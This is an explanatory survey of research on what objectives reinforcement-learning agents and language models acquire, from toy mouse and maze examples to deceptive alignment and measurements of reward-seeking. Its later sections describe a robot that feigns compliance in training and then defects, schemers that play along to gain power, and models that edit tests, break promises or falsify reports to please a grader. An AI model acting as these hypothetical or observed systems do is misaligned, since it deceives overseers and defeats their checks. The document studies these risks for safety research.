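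An internal reward can favour a behaviour long before that behaviour leads to success. In another experiment, an agent spent the first 10,000 steps of its life with two boxes that held no food. For the next 10,000 steps, the boxes refilled with food whenever they closed. The best internal reward favoured opening boxes, so the agent opened them during the first half of its life and already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared.

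Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that an internal reward different from the designer's own measure helps because the agent is limited. They tested agents that could plan only a few steps ahead, agents that ignored what they couldn't see, and agents with other mistaken assumptions, and a well-chosen internal reward helped in each case (recounted in Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*). An agent that knew its full situation and had enough time to learn would do equally well with the designer's measure as its reward.

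The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion about people. They argue that people who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by aiming only to do so, but that people without this understanding leave more if they value food and sex for their own sake. On their account, limited understanding explains why evolution produced people with goals other than reproduction.

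The experiments show that when a limited agent has a separate internal reward, selection for high scores can favour one that differs from the training reward. They don't show how often trained networks come to have a separate internal reward. The researchers specified the internal reward separately from the rest of the agent and searched through thousands of candidates. Ordinary training adjusts all of a network's parameters together, and the network may have no separate internal reward.

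### Treating means as ends

Valuing water helped the thirsty agent because drinking was a means to eating. But an agent rewarded for a means may neglect the end, like the chess program that captures pieces but loses the game. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly such an agent can perform, using an example with three states. We can picture the states as a nest, a cold tunnel and a piece of cheese.

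In the nest, the mouse receives a reward of 0. It can stay or try to leave, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it enters the tunnel, where it receives a reward of −1 at each step. It can stay there or move on to the cheese, which gives a reward of M. After eating, it returns to the nest.

The best policy is always to move on. In the long run, the mouse then spends a fraction 1/(1 + 2ε) of its steps in the nest and ε/(1 + 2ε) in each of the other two states, so its average reward per step is

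ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

With ε = 0.1 and M = 13, this is exactly 1. The worst policy is to enter the tunnel and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

The tunnel is unpleasant but valuable, because it leads to the cheese. Its value is the total reward the mouse can expect from there on, beyond the average of 1 per step. If we set the nest's value at 0, the cheese has a value of 12, because eating it brings 13 in a single step, 12 more than the average. The tunnel has a value of 10, because the mouse first receives −1 for a step, which is 2 below the average.

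Now suppose the reward that the mouse maximises confuses reward with value to a degree κ, between 0 and 1:

proxy = (1 − κ) × reward + κ × value.

| | True reward | Value | Proxy, κ = 0.1 | Proxy, κ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tunnel | −1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.75 |
| Cheese | 13 | 12 | 12.9 | 12.75 |
| Average per step, always moving on | 1 | | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Average per step, staying in the tunnel | −1 | | 0.1 | 1.75 |

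At κ = 0.1, the mouse still gets the most proxy reward by going for the cheese. At κ = 0.25, it gets the most proxy reward by staying in the tunnel forever, where its true reward is the lowest possible. The cheese is still worth far more to it than the tunnel, but going for the cheese means a long wait in the nest afterwards.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, can cause severe misalignment if M is sufficiently large and ε sufficiently small. With the numbers above, the best policy changes only when κ passes 12/61, or about 0.20, but with M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 it changes at about 0.011. The danger is therefore greatest where the best outcomes are rare and the agent can stay as long as it likes at a step on the way to them.

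Potential-based shaping avoids this danger. If each state's potential equals its value and there is no discount, the mouse gains 10 on entering the tunnel but nothing extra for staying.

The confusion can arise when designers learn a reward from people's choices. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward that explains their choices, on the assumption that they judge only what happens within each clip. But someone who sees a mouse enter the tunnel may approve because cheese is likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge in this way, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This is complete confusion (κ = 1), provided that the comparisons connect all the states. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

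In a 2018 study, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, whose learned reward is high whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could earn more reward by encouraging short periods of resistance without building up to longer ones. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of confusion is probably too strict for real cases like these.

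In all these examples, the designers train the agent on a reward that already contains the mistake, so the training reward differs from the intended goal. An internal objective could contain the same mistake even if the training reward were correct, but training would usually expose it, since a mouse that sat in the tunnel would score badly. The mistake could survive if the tunnel had nowhere to stop during training. Liking the tunnel would then not lower the mouse's score until someone added a resting place, much as liking keys barely lowered the agent's score in the keys and chests game until keys outnumbered chests.

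### Predicting preferences from the training history

If several things accompany the reward in training, an agent could come to value any of them, or all of them to different degrees. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young try to predict these preferences from what the agent was trained on. They trained 298 agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. All the agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second object for 3 million more. For 190 agents, training also included a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

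Each trained agent then ran 100 times in each of 276 test environments, one for each pair of 24 objects. Some of these objects had shapes or colours that had never been a goal. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

They began by checking whether the choices were consistent enough to predict. They gave each object a score V for each agent and assumed that

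P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(V_B − V_A)),

which is the Boltzmann policy for two options with β = 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. This is good evidence that the agents had stable behavioural objectives, because training on one goal at a time gives an agent little reason to rank other objects consistently.

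Shape usually affected the agents' preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and the colour black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal learns little about a new signal if a familiar one already predicts the reward.

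Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, reproduces these effects with a much simpler learner. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object is a list φ with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each feature it lacks, and its value is

v = φ · S w.

The matrix S sets how strongly each feature affects learning. The simple learner reaches its training goal, rather than nothing, with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)), and training adjusts w to increase

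J = p + τ h(p),

where h(p) is the entropy of the choice and τ is its weight. The entropy term keeps the learner from becoming completely certain. The gradient of J is

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ.

The learner therefore always moves w in the direction Sᵀφ, which depends on the features of the current goal, and stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If each stage lasts long enough, its effect is

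new w = old w + [(1/τ − φ · S w_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ.

Geometrically this is a projection, which moves w to the nearest point where the current goal has a value of 1/τ.

An invented example has three features: cross, ring and red. Let S be a diagonal matrix with entries 2, 2 and 1, so shapes affect learning more than colour. Let w start at zero, and let τ = 0.5, so each stage ends when its goal is worth 2.

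| Training | Cross | Ring | Red | Red cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Red ring only | 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.28 | 1.60 | 0.72 | 2.00 | 2.32 |

After training on the red cross, the agent already values the red ring at 0.40 because it is red. Training on the red ring then has to add only 1.60, of which 1.28 goes to the ring shape and 0.32 to the colour. The added value for red also raises the red cross to 2.32. The agent therefore prefers the red cross, which it no longer trains on, and chooses it about 58% of the time when it goes for one of the two objects. If the order of training is reversed, the agent prefers the red ring.

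We can apply the same formula to the mouse. In training, a right turn leads to both the right end and the cheese. Suppose position affects learning twice as strongly as cheese does. With τ = 0.5, the mouse learns a value of 1.6 for "right end" and 0.4 for "cheese". It would turn right 88% of the time in training and 77% of the time with the cheese on the left. It would have a mixture of goals, as did the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied, which was attracted to both the corner and the cheese.

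Brown and Young applied the method to the real agents by fitting one set of 57 parameters, including the entries of S, to the behaviour of all 298. They compared this model with simpler versions, measuring error as the average divergence between predicted and observed probabilities.

| Method | Error | More frequent choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 87.1% |
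| Ignoring effects of one feature on another | 0.177 | 84.2% |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | – |

These figures come from the same agents that supplied the 57 numbers, but that seems to matter little. When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, the error on the held-out histories was 0.153. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training had an error of 0.185 on agents with two stages, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities. Accuracy was lower, at 79%, when they excluded runs that reached neither object and predicted only the choice between the two. Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices had an error of 0.092, so the training history leaves a good deal unexplained.

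The comparison suggests that predicting an agent's preferences requires knowing what it learned earlier, but usually not in what order. Order mattered when two goals shared a feature, as in the example, but this accounted for little of the variation across all the agents.

The method has been tried on only one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each training history. It also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. The researchers know the relevant features in the maze because they designed its coloured shapes, but nobody has such a list for a language model. The numbers in S must also come from tests of similar agents, so the method extends known tendencies to new training histories but doesn't explain why a network learns about crosses more easily than colours.

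### Simple policies before good ones

When an agent trains on a second goal and the first is absent, its preference for the first does not reduce its reward. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied agents whose proxy lowered their reward. In their main example, a simulated mouse had to reach cheese in an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of the training levels and equally likely to be anywhere in the rest.

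The mouse's policy went through three stages during training, changing little for long periods and then changing quickly. At first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it took a shortest route to the top left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on such a route. Finally it went straight to the cheese. If training had stopped in the middle stage, the result would have been an agent that competently sought the corner, rather than one that sought the cheese less skillfully.

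Elliott and colleagues explain this with singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how learners trade accuracy against complexity. They consider an idealised learner that gives every setting of the network's parameters a probability, and lowers the probability of settings with high regret as it sees more runs. After n runs, the total probability of a small region of similar settings is roughly proportional to exp(−F), where

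F = nG + λ ln n.

Here G is the regret of the region's best policy, and λ is that policy's local learning coefficient, which measures complexity. A low λ means that many nearby parameter settings have almost the same regret.

The cost of regret grows in proportion to n, but the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy with higher regret can therefore be more probable at first, and a complex policy with lower regret takes over later. If policy 1 is the simple one and policy 2 the complex one, the change comes at about the n for which

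n / ln n = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂).

For the mouse at the fork, policy 1 might always turn right and policy 2 might go to the cheese. Suppose λ is 200 higher for policy 2. Policy 1 misses one piece of cheese in every level where the cheese is on the left, so its regret equals the fraction of such levels.

| Training levels with the cheese on the left | Runs before the cheese-seeking policy becomes more probable |
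|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | About 250,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3 million |
| None | Never |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why an agent may keep a proxy through a long training run even if some levels penalise it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar trend in their agents, which needed much longer training to overcome a proxy when the levels that penalised it were rare.

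Other researchers had already seen sudden improvement in reinforcement learning. The theory makes the more specific prediction that complexity should rise whenever regret suddenly falls. Elliott and colleagues estimated λ for 25 agents, using the training settings that most often produced both changes of policy. The average was about 28 in the first period, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and it rose sharply at the changes. During the final period, the estimate gradually fell although the behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that the network was finding a simpler way to represent the same policy.

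Agents also took longer to abandon their early random movement towards the corner when the discount γ was closer to 1, and some then began seeking cheese without a corner-seeking period. This makes sense because a discount close to 1 reduces the reward lost by taking a slow route, so agents gain less reward by leaving the simple policy.

The theory describes the idealised learner, which weighs all the parameter settings at once, while ordinary training follows gradients from one setting to the next. The exact relation between the two is still unknown. The proof also assumes that no run can earn more than the best expected return from its starting point, which excludes many environments where luck matters. So far the experiments show that some of the theory's qualitative predictions hold in one small grid.

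Even so, they give designers reason to be careful about extrapolating from partly trained agents. A designer who tested the mouse in its middle period would be studying an agent that seeks the corner, which further training would replace with one that seeks cheese. Further training could also make things worse if the policy with the lowest regret in training is one the designer doesn't want. Elliott and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a general tendency to acquire resources might be simpler for a network to represent than a separate strategy for every task, and so training might favor it even if it obtained somewhat less reward. A motive to obtain reward itself could have the same advantage.

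## Objectives that concern the training process itself

Adding levels with the cheese on the left can correct a mouse that seeks the right-hand end, because "cheese" and "right end" earn different scores there. This remedy may not work on an agent whose objective refers to its grader, meaning the program or person that assigns the score. Suppose a mouse works out what the grader will reward in each level and then does it. It goes to the cheese on either side, and it would do equally well in any other level its trainers chose to score. Although more environments usually help an observer tell two rewards apart, adding scored levels cannot penalise a mouse for wanting a high score.

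Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese and scored on how well it does. If it wants the score itself, it is hard to tell apart from a mouse that wants cheese. The same is true of a mouse that wants something later and needs good scores now to get it. Both do what the training reward favors for as long as someone is scoring them. They may stop finding cheese when the scoring ends, or when there is an easier way to get the score.

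The mouse at the fork is too simple to have either objective. To have one, an agent would need situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is a model in training and roughly what the training rewards. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, expects advanced systems that work on the public internet to acquire this knowledge by default, because it is useful to them and easy to find. Turner's argument that trained agents will not come to value reward itself did not cover agents that start as language models, which are the ones most likely to know about their training.

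### Deceptive alignment

In deceptive alignment, a system pursues the training objective only as a means to its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a 3-by-3 grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training lasts two episodes, and deployment lasts the next three. If the robot goes to B during training, the training process permanently changes its objective to A. After training, the robot's objective can no longer change. The robot knows all this and has three plans worth comparing.

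| Plan | Training | Deployment | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B, A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Go to B in the second episode | A, B | A, A, A | 1 |
| Wait for deployment | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |

By the robot's present objective, waiting is best. It therefore behaves perfectly throughout training and stops as soon as training ends.

Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this to happen, and the example shows what goes wrong without each of them.

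1. The system's objective must extend across parameter updates, the changes that training makes to the network. A robot that cares only about the current episode goes straight to B, and training corrects it.
2. The system must know that something is selecting it for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. A robot that did not know this would expect to reach B five times by going there every time.
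3. The system must expect the threat of modification to end. If all five episodes were training, no plan would reach B more than once, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

The argument depends mostly on the first condition. Suppose the robot values a visit to B in each later episode δ times as much as one in the episode before. Waiting is then worth δ² + δ³ + δ⁴, while going to B at once is worth 1, so waiting is better only if δ is above about 0.68. The robot therefore has to care a good deal about what happens after the current episode, and Hubinger and colleagues find it unclear when training would encourage such an objective. They think the most likely case is a task that requires it, for example one where actions have permanent effects on later episodes.

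Carlsmith points out that training penalises a concern for later episodes whenever that concern reduces reward in the current one. This depends on what counts as an episode. Programmers may call each conversation an episode even though the updates also depend on what happens in the next conversation. In that case, training would unintentionally teach the system to plan across conversations.

Waiting also helps only if the robot's objective survives training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that once a system cooperates fully with training, its objective will "crystallize". The objective no longer affects what the system does, so training puts little pressure on it to change. Carlsmith notes that, with nothing holding it in place, the objective might instead drift to another that also leads the system to cooperate. In the grid, if the robot's concern for B survives training with probability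 g, waiting yields 3g visits on average, so it is better than going to B at once only if g is above one third.

The story also requires the robot to learn that training favours corner A while still wanting corner B. Training might instead make A the robot's objective. Hubinger and colleagues think the robot could learn what training favours before its objective changes to A, especially if it can remember earlier episodes, because each update changes the objective only slightly. They call this analysis speculative.

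### Reward as an end and reward as a means

Carlsmith avoids the term "deceptive alignment", partly because people use it for several kinds of deception, and partly because a system that exploits a badly written reward may not look aligned even in training. Carlsmith's broader term is "training-gamer", for a system that understands its training and deliberately aims at the reward for the current episode. Some training-gamers would want this reward for its own sake. Others, which Carlsmith calls schemers, would want it because good scores help them, or other AI systems, gain power later. The robot in the grid is close to a schemer, though it only wants to be free to visit B.

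Both kinds earn the same scores, but they should respond differently to an "honest test". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes one version, in which developers truthfully offer a system full control of its own training inside an isolated computer. They then watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to deploy it, whereas a schemer should decline because it needs to be deployed. The test works only if the system believes the offer, and a system that had learned how developers usually test models might well doubt it.

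The main argument for expecting schemers is that good scores would be useful for a very wide variety of long-term goals, while few other goals lead to good scores in every training situation. If training picked at random among all the goals that score well, it would probably pick a schemer's. But training does not pick at random. In Carlsmith's example, schemers' goals outnumber other suitable goals by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, yet 100 updates that each eliminated half of the remaining schemers' goals would cancel that advantage.

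Whether training favors scheming depends partly on how much extra computation scheming requires. A schemer has to work out that it should play along with training, and keep checking whether it still should. Carlsmith supposes that the initial reasoning alone takes 10 of the 10,000 successive steps a network can compute, or 0.1%. A schemer's goal could be simpler, because many different goals lead to scheming and training could produce a simple one, but Carlsmith estimates that this would save at most a millionth of the network's parameters. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how much saving a step matters in training relative to saving a parameter, and a system that remembered its decision would not have to repeat the reasoning. Carlsmith's overall estimate, admittedly from the gut, is a probability of about 25% that scheming would arise in a somewhat better than human system that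 pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained by the standard methods of 2023.

### The behavioural selection model

Redwood Research compares such motives using the behavioural selection model, which dates from 2025. The model treats an agent's behaviour as the product of motives that gain or lose influence during training. It asks which motives lead to actions that give those same motives more influence later. The reasoning follows a causal graph, which for the mouse could be a single chain:

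turn → object reached → reward → influence in deployment → later consequences

"Influence in deployment" means that the motive still guides the mouse's behaviour after training. To determine a motive's fitness from the graph, an observer identifies what a mouse with that motive seeks, works out what actions a competent mouse would take to get it, and follows the arrows from those actions to influence in deployment.

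Suppose training now has 100 levels, with the cheese equally often on each side. In 10 levels, the sensor that detects cheese is faulty and responds only to a yellow sponge at the opposite end. The table leaves out random errors and applies to a mouse that knows about the faulty sensor.

| What the mouse seeks | Reward in training | What it does when nobody is scoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Right end | 50 | Goes right |
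| Cheese | 90 | Finds cheese |
| Reward | 100 | Unclear |
| Power later, for which it must be deployed | 100 | Seeks power |
| Cheese, or the sponge if there is one | 100 | Goes to the sponge if there is one, otherwise finds cheese |

The reward-seeking mouse gets a perfect score because reward is the only route to influence in this graph. The schemer wants something that comes after influence, so it has to obtain influence first. The mouse with mixed motives seeks the cheese and the sponge, which both come before reward. Neither earns reward in every level, but at least one of them does in each level. The designers wanted the mouse to seek cheese, but a mouse that seeks only cheese falls short of a perfect score because the grader makes mistakes.

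A motive can do well in training even when what it seeks has no effect on training. A mouse might want a high number in the file where the programmer records its scores. Changing the file would not change the mouse's influence, but if finding cheese is the only way to raise the number, the mouse will find cheese. The motive's fitness then depends on the mouse's abilities, since a mouse that could edit the file would no longer need the cheese.

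Reward-seekers are one kind of what Redwood Research calls fitness-seekers, which want influence in deployment or something that leads almost directly to it. Another kind wants only to have its current action reinforced. It may be less dangerous, because seizing power with a single action would be very hard. A third kind wants influence itself and would give up reward to keep it, so it should pass a test that honestly offers reward and that a reward-seeker would fail. Developers who keep retraining systems that fail this test might therefore end up with one that wants influence, or with a reward-seeker that no longer believes the offer.

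A motive with high fitness may still be unlikely to arise, because the behaviour that would earn the most reward may never occur during training, and a motive that appears early can change which behaviours occur later. Without some account of which goals networks learn easily, the number of goals a schemer could have is also weak evidence that training will produce one. Redwood Research suggests that a schemer's extra reasoning might weaken, because training never requires the part that determines when to stop seeking reward. Mixtures of motives are at a disadvantage on new kinds of task because each kind needs a suitable motive, whereas a reward-seeker can apply the one it has.

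Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from an AI safety research group, shows how much can depend on where training starts. In its simplest form, the agent draws one of several motives at random, and each motive's probability is proportional to exp(θ). Training changes each θ at the rate

probability of the motive × (its reward − the average reward).

Two motives that earn the same reward get the same second factor, so the more common one grows faster and pulls further ahead.

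Suppose a useless motive starts with a probability of 91%, an aligned one with 6% and a misaligned one with 3%. The last two always succeed in training. By the time the agent succeeds 99% of the time, the aligned motive is about 28 times as likely as the misaligned one, up from twice as likely at the start. If the starting probabilities of these two motives were swapped, the misaligned motive would have the same lead, and the agent's scores during training would be identical. The difference would appear only in a situation where the two motives lead to different actions.

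A motive's starting advantage protects it less well against another motive that earns more reward. Geodesic gives the example of an agent that can solve only 80% of its tasks honestly but can cheat on all of them. If cheating is rare enough at first, the agent learns to solve the tasks honestly, but it still switches to cheating with enough further training. These models have three options and no language, so they show that such effects are possible but not how strong they are in large systems.

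The behavioural selection model also leaves out reflection. An agent that thinks about its own motives might, as people do, change them for reasons unrelated to what earned reward. The model's author has since stressed this omission and acknowledged that reflection might even be the main cause of AI systems' motives. Motives could also change after training, as agents exchange ideas or keep learning during deployment. The model therefore seems most useful for systems that are strongly shaped by training and have little chance to reconsider what they want.

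### Varied training and reward-seeking

Varied training levels were a remedy when the proxy was a corner or a dish. *Physics of RL*, a toy model from 2026, suggests that variety could make reward-seeking more likely. The model sorts an agent's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward, with probability p, and those that don't. Its average reward is

p × s_R + (1 − p) × s_L,

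where s_R is the average reward of the attempts that involve such reasoning and s_L is that of the others. The "local" skill s_L consists of habits that suit one environment. Training raises the log odds of reasoning about reward at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L),

and it improves each skill in proportion to how often the agent uses it.

Suppose the agent initially reasons about reward with probability p = 0.001, and succeeds with probability s_R = 0.8 when it does and s_L = 0.3 when it uses a local skill. Reasoning about reward works much better, but the agent does it so rarely that the log odds of doing it rise at a rate of only 0.0005. If both skills are equally easy to learn, the log odds of success by local skill rise at a rate of about 0.21, some 400 times as fast. The local skill will probably catch up before reasoning about reward becomes common. Suppose instead that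 the agent trains in 1,000 such environments at once. If learning to reason about reward transfers fully between environments and local skills don't transfer at all, the rate for reasoning about reward rises to 0.5, while the rate for each local skill stays at 0.21.

In the model's simulations, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win. The relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. This result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The model also assumes that improving a local skill does not help an agent that reasons about reward, which the author considers unrealistic.

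Readers of the model raised two further objections. First, arithmetic also transfers well between tasks, so transfer alone can't distinguish reward-seeking. Second, the model attaches no penalty to skills, but an agent that needs local skill anyway may gain little by also thinking about reward. Nobody has yet tested the prediction on trained systems. A proposed test would use small language models, in which researchers could set the advantage of reward-seeking and then measure how it transfers.

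### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing, one way to tell them apart is to change what they believe the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published in July 2026 by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, presents a method for doing this. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be part of training, a test or a system that monitors the model in use.

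Telling a model in its instructions what the grader prefers is not a reliable test. When Højmark and colleagues tried it, one model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, and another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. The researchers therefore instilled a belief about the grader by further training the model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. These documents describe what the grader rewards but never how an AI system behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

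A belief about the grader alone turned out not to be enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. One model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and followed it. The method therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a feature f and the developer wants its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies show the feature, the measure of reward-seeking is

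gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

For the mouse, let f be a turn towards the cheese when the cheese is on the left. One copy learns that the grader rewards cheese while the owner wants the mouse at the right end, and the other learns the reverse. Each copy makes the turn it favours 9 times in 10.

| What the mouse is after | R₁ | R₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
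| Whatever the owner wants | 0.1 | 0.9 | −4.4 |
| Reward for its own sake | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| Reward now, for the sake of power later | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.4 |

The method cannot distinguish the last two rows by the gap, because a mouse that wants reward for its own sake and a scheming mouse respond to the grader in the same way.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. They then tested whether the method could identify each target from harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. It identified the right target every time on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and the leadership, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's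 training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new role least well. Their explanation is plausible, but the check succeeded only in part.

### Results on language models

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots, or checkpoints, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. For one test, the documents put honesty in conflict with completing the task. The model then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, although it needed that tool to finish its task.

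| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the log odds of breaking its promise are ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90 and ln(0.09/0.91) = −2.31, a difference of 4.2. For the early checkpoint, they are −0.41 and −1.15, a difference of 0.75. The change of belief therefore multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, also produced a small gap early in training and a much larger one later.

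Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than it had before training on the documents. Believing that the grader rewards completion should not make a model more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in the model's reasoning, whatever the documents implied about the grader. Comparing the two copies with each other partly controls for this effect because both read about honesty, whereas comparing one copy with the original model would have been misleading. In the late checkpoint, the belief that the grader rewards completion left the rate of broken promises near its original level, which would make sense if the model already believed this.

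The trend also appeared in coding style. Across 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Gaps between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader changed much less. However, the gap between grader and user probably shrank on programming tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

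One possible explanation is that the late checkpoint remembered the documents better. It mentioned them more often in its reasoning, even among attempts of similar length. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only attempts in which the model correctly recalled what an authority wanted. The average gap still grew, but on ten of the task sets this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts. Better memory probably contributed to the trend, but it does not seem to account for all of it.

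Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Another research group had rewarded a version of gpt-oss-120b for passing software tests, and it had learned to edit the tests. On a choice between two ways of writing a loop, its two copies differed by an average of 86 percentage points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the gpt-oss-120b cheater seems to have learned a broader tendency to favour what the grader rewards, in addition to learning to edit tests.

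Positive results are easier to interpret than negative ones. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. A more capable model might also recognize a belief as implanted and hide its reaction. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of one family of models.

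The gap also applies only to the kind of situation tested. A model may think about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training, yet rely in ordinary conversation on habits that please users. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of inputs, and most of their inputs were short programming tasks.

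## Inferring the objective of a language model

Højmark and colleagues tested language models for one motive, a concern with what the grader rewards. Other researchers try to infer a model's whole reward from the text it writes. Pretraining creates a difficulty here that does not arise with the mouse. In this first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from many sources, and it picks up habits from them. It may often write "thank you" simply because people do, so the model's reward need not favour a phrase that it writes often.

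After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model, training it further to give better answers. An observer who has both the pretrained and fine-tuned versions can see which answers became more frequent and infer a reward from the change.

### The reward implied by fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, which developers fit to people's comparisons of answers. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually the version it started from. For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

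Σ π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − λ ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The part with the logarithm adds up to the divergence of π from π_ref, which measures how different the two are, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show how to find the best policy. Dividing by −λ turns the problem into a search for the smallest value of

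Σ π × ln[π / (π_ref × exp(r/λ))].

Let Z be the sum of π_ref × exp(r/λ) over all answers to the prompt. Dividing by Z gives a set of probabilities that add up to 1:

π\* = π_ref × exp(r/λ) / Z.

The quantity to minimise is then the divergence of π from π\*, minus ln Z. The policy cannot affect Z, and a divergence is 0 if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π\*. Taking logarithms gives the reward:

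r(x, y) = λ ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ ln Z(x).

If the reference model gave every answer the same probability, π\* would be the Boltzmann policy with β = 1/λ. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it can't be inferred from behaviour. The same is true of the free number ν for each of the mouse's levels.

In an invented example, a prompt has four possible answers and λ is 0.1.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implied reward |
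|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.11 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The fine-tuned model gives answer B twice as often as answer D, but D has the higher implied reward because fine-tuning made B less frequent and left D's frequency unchanged.

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to simplify training. In the usual model of how people choose between two answers, only the difference between the answers' rewards matters, so the term that depends only on the prompt cancels. This let them train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Every fine-tuned model has an implied reward, so an implied reward is not evidence that a model has a goal.

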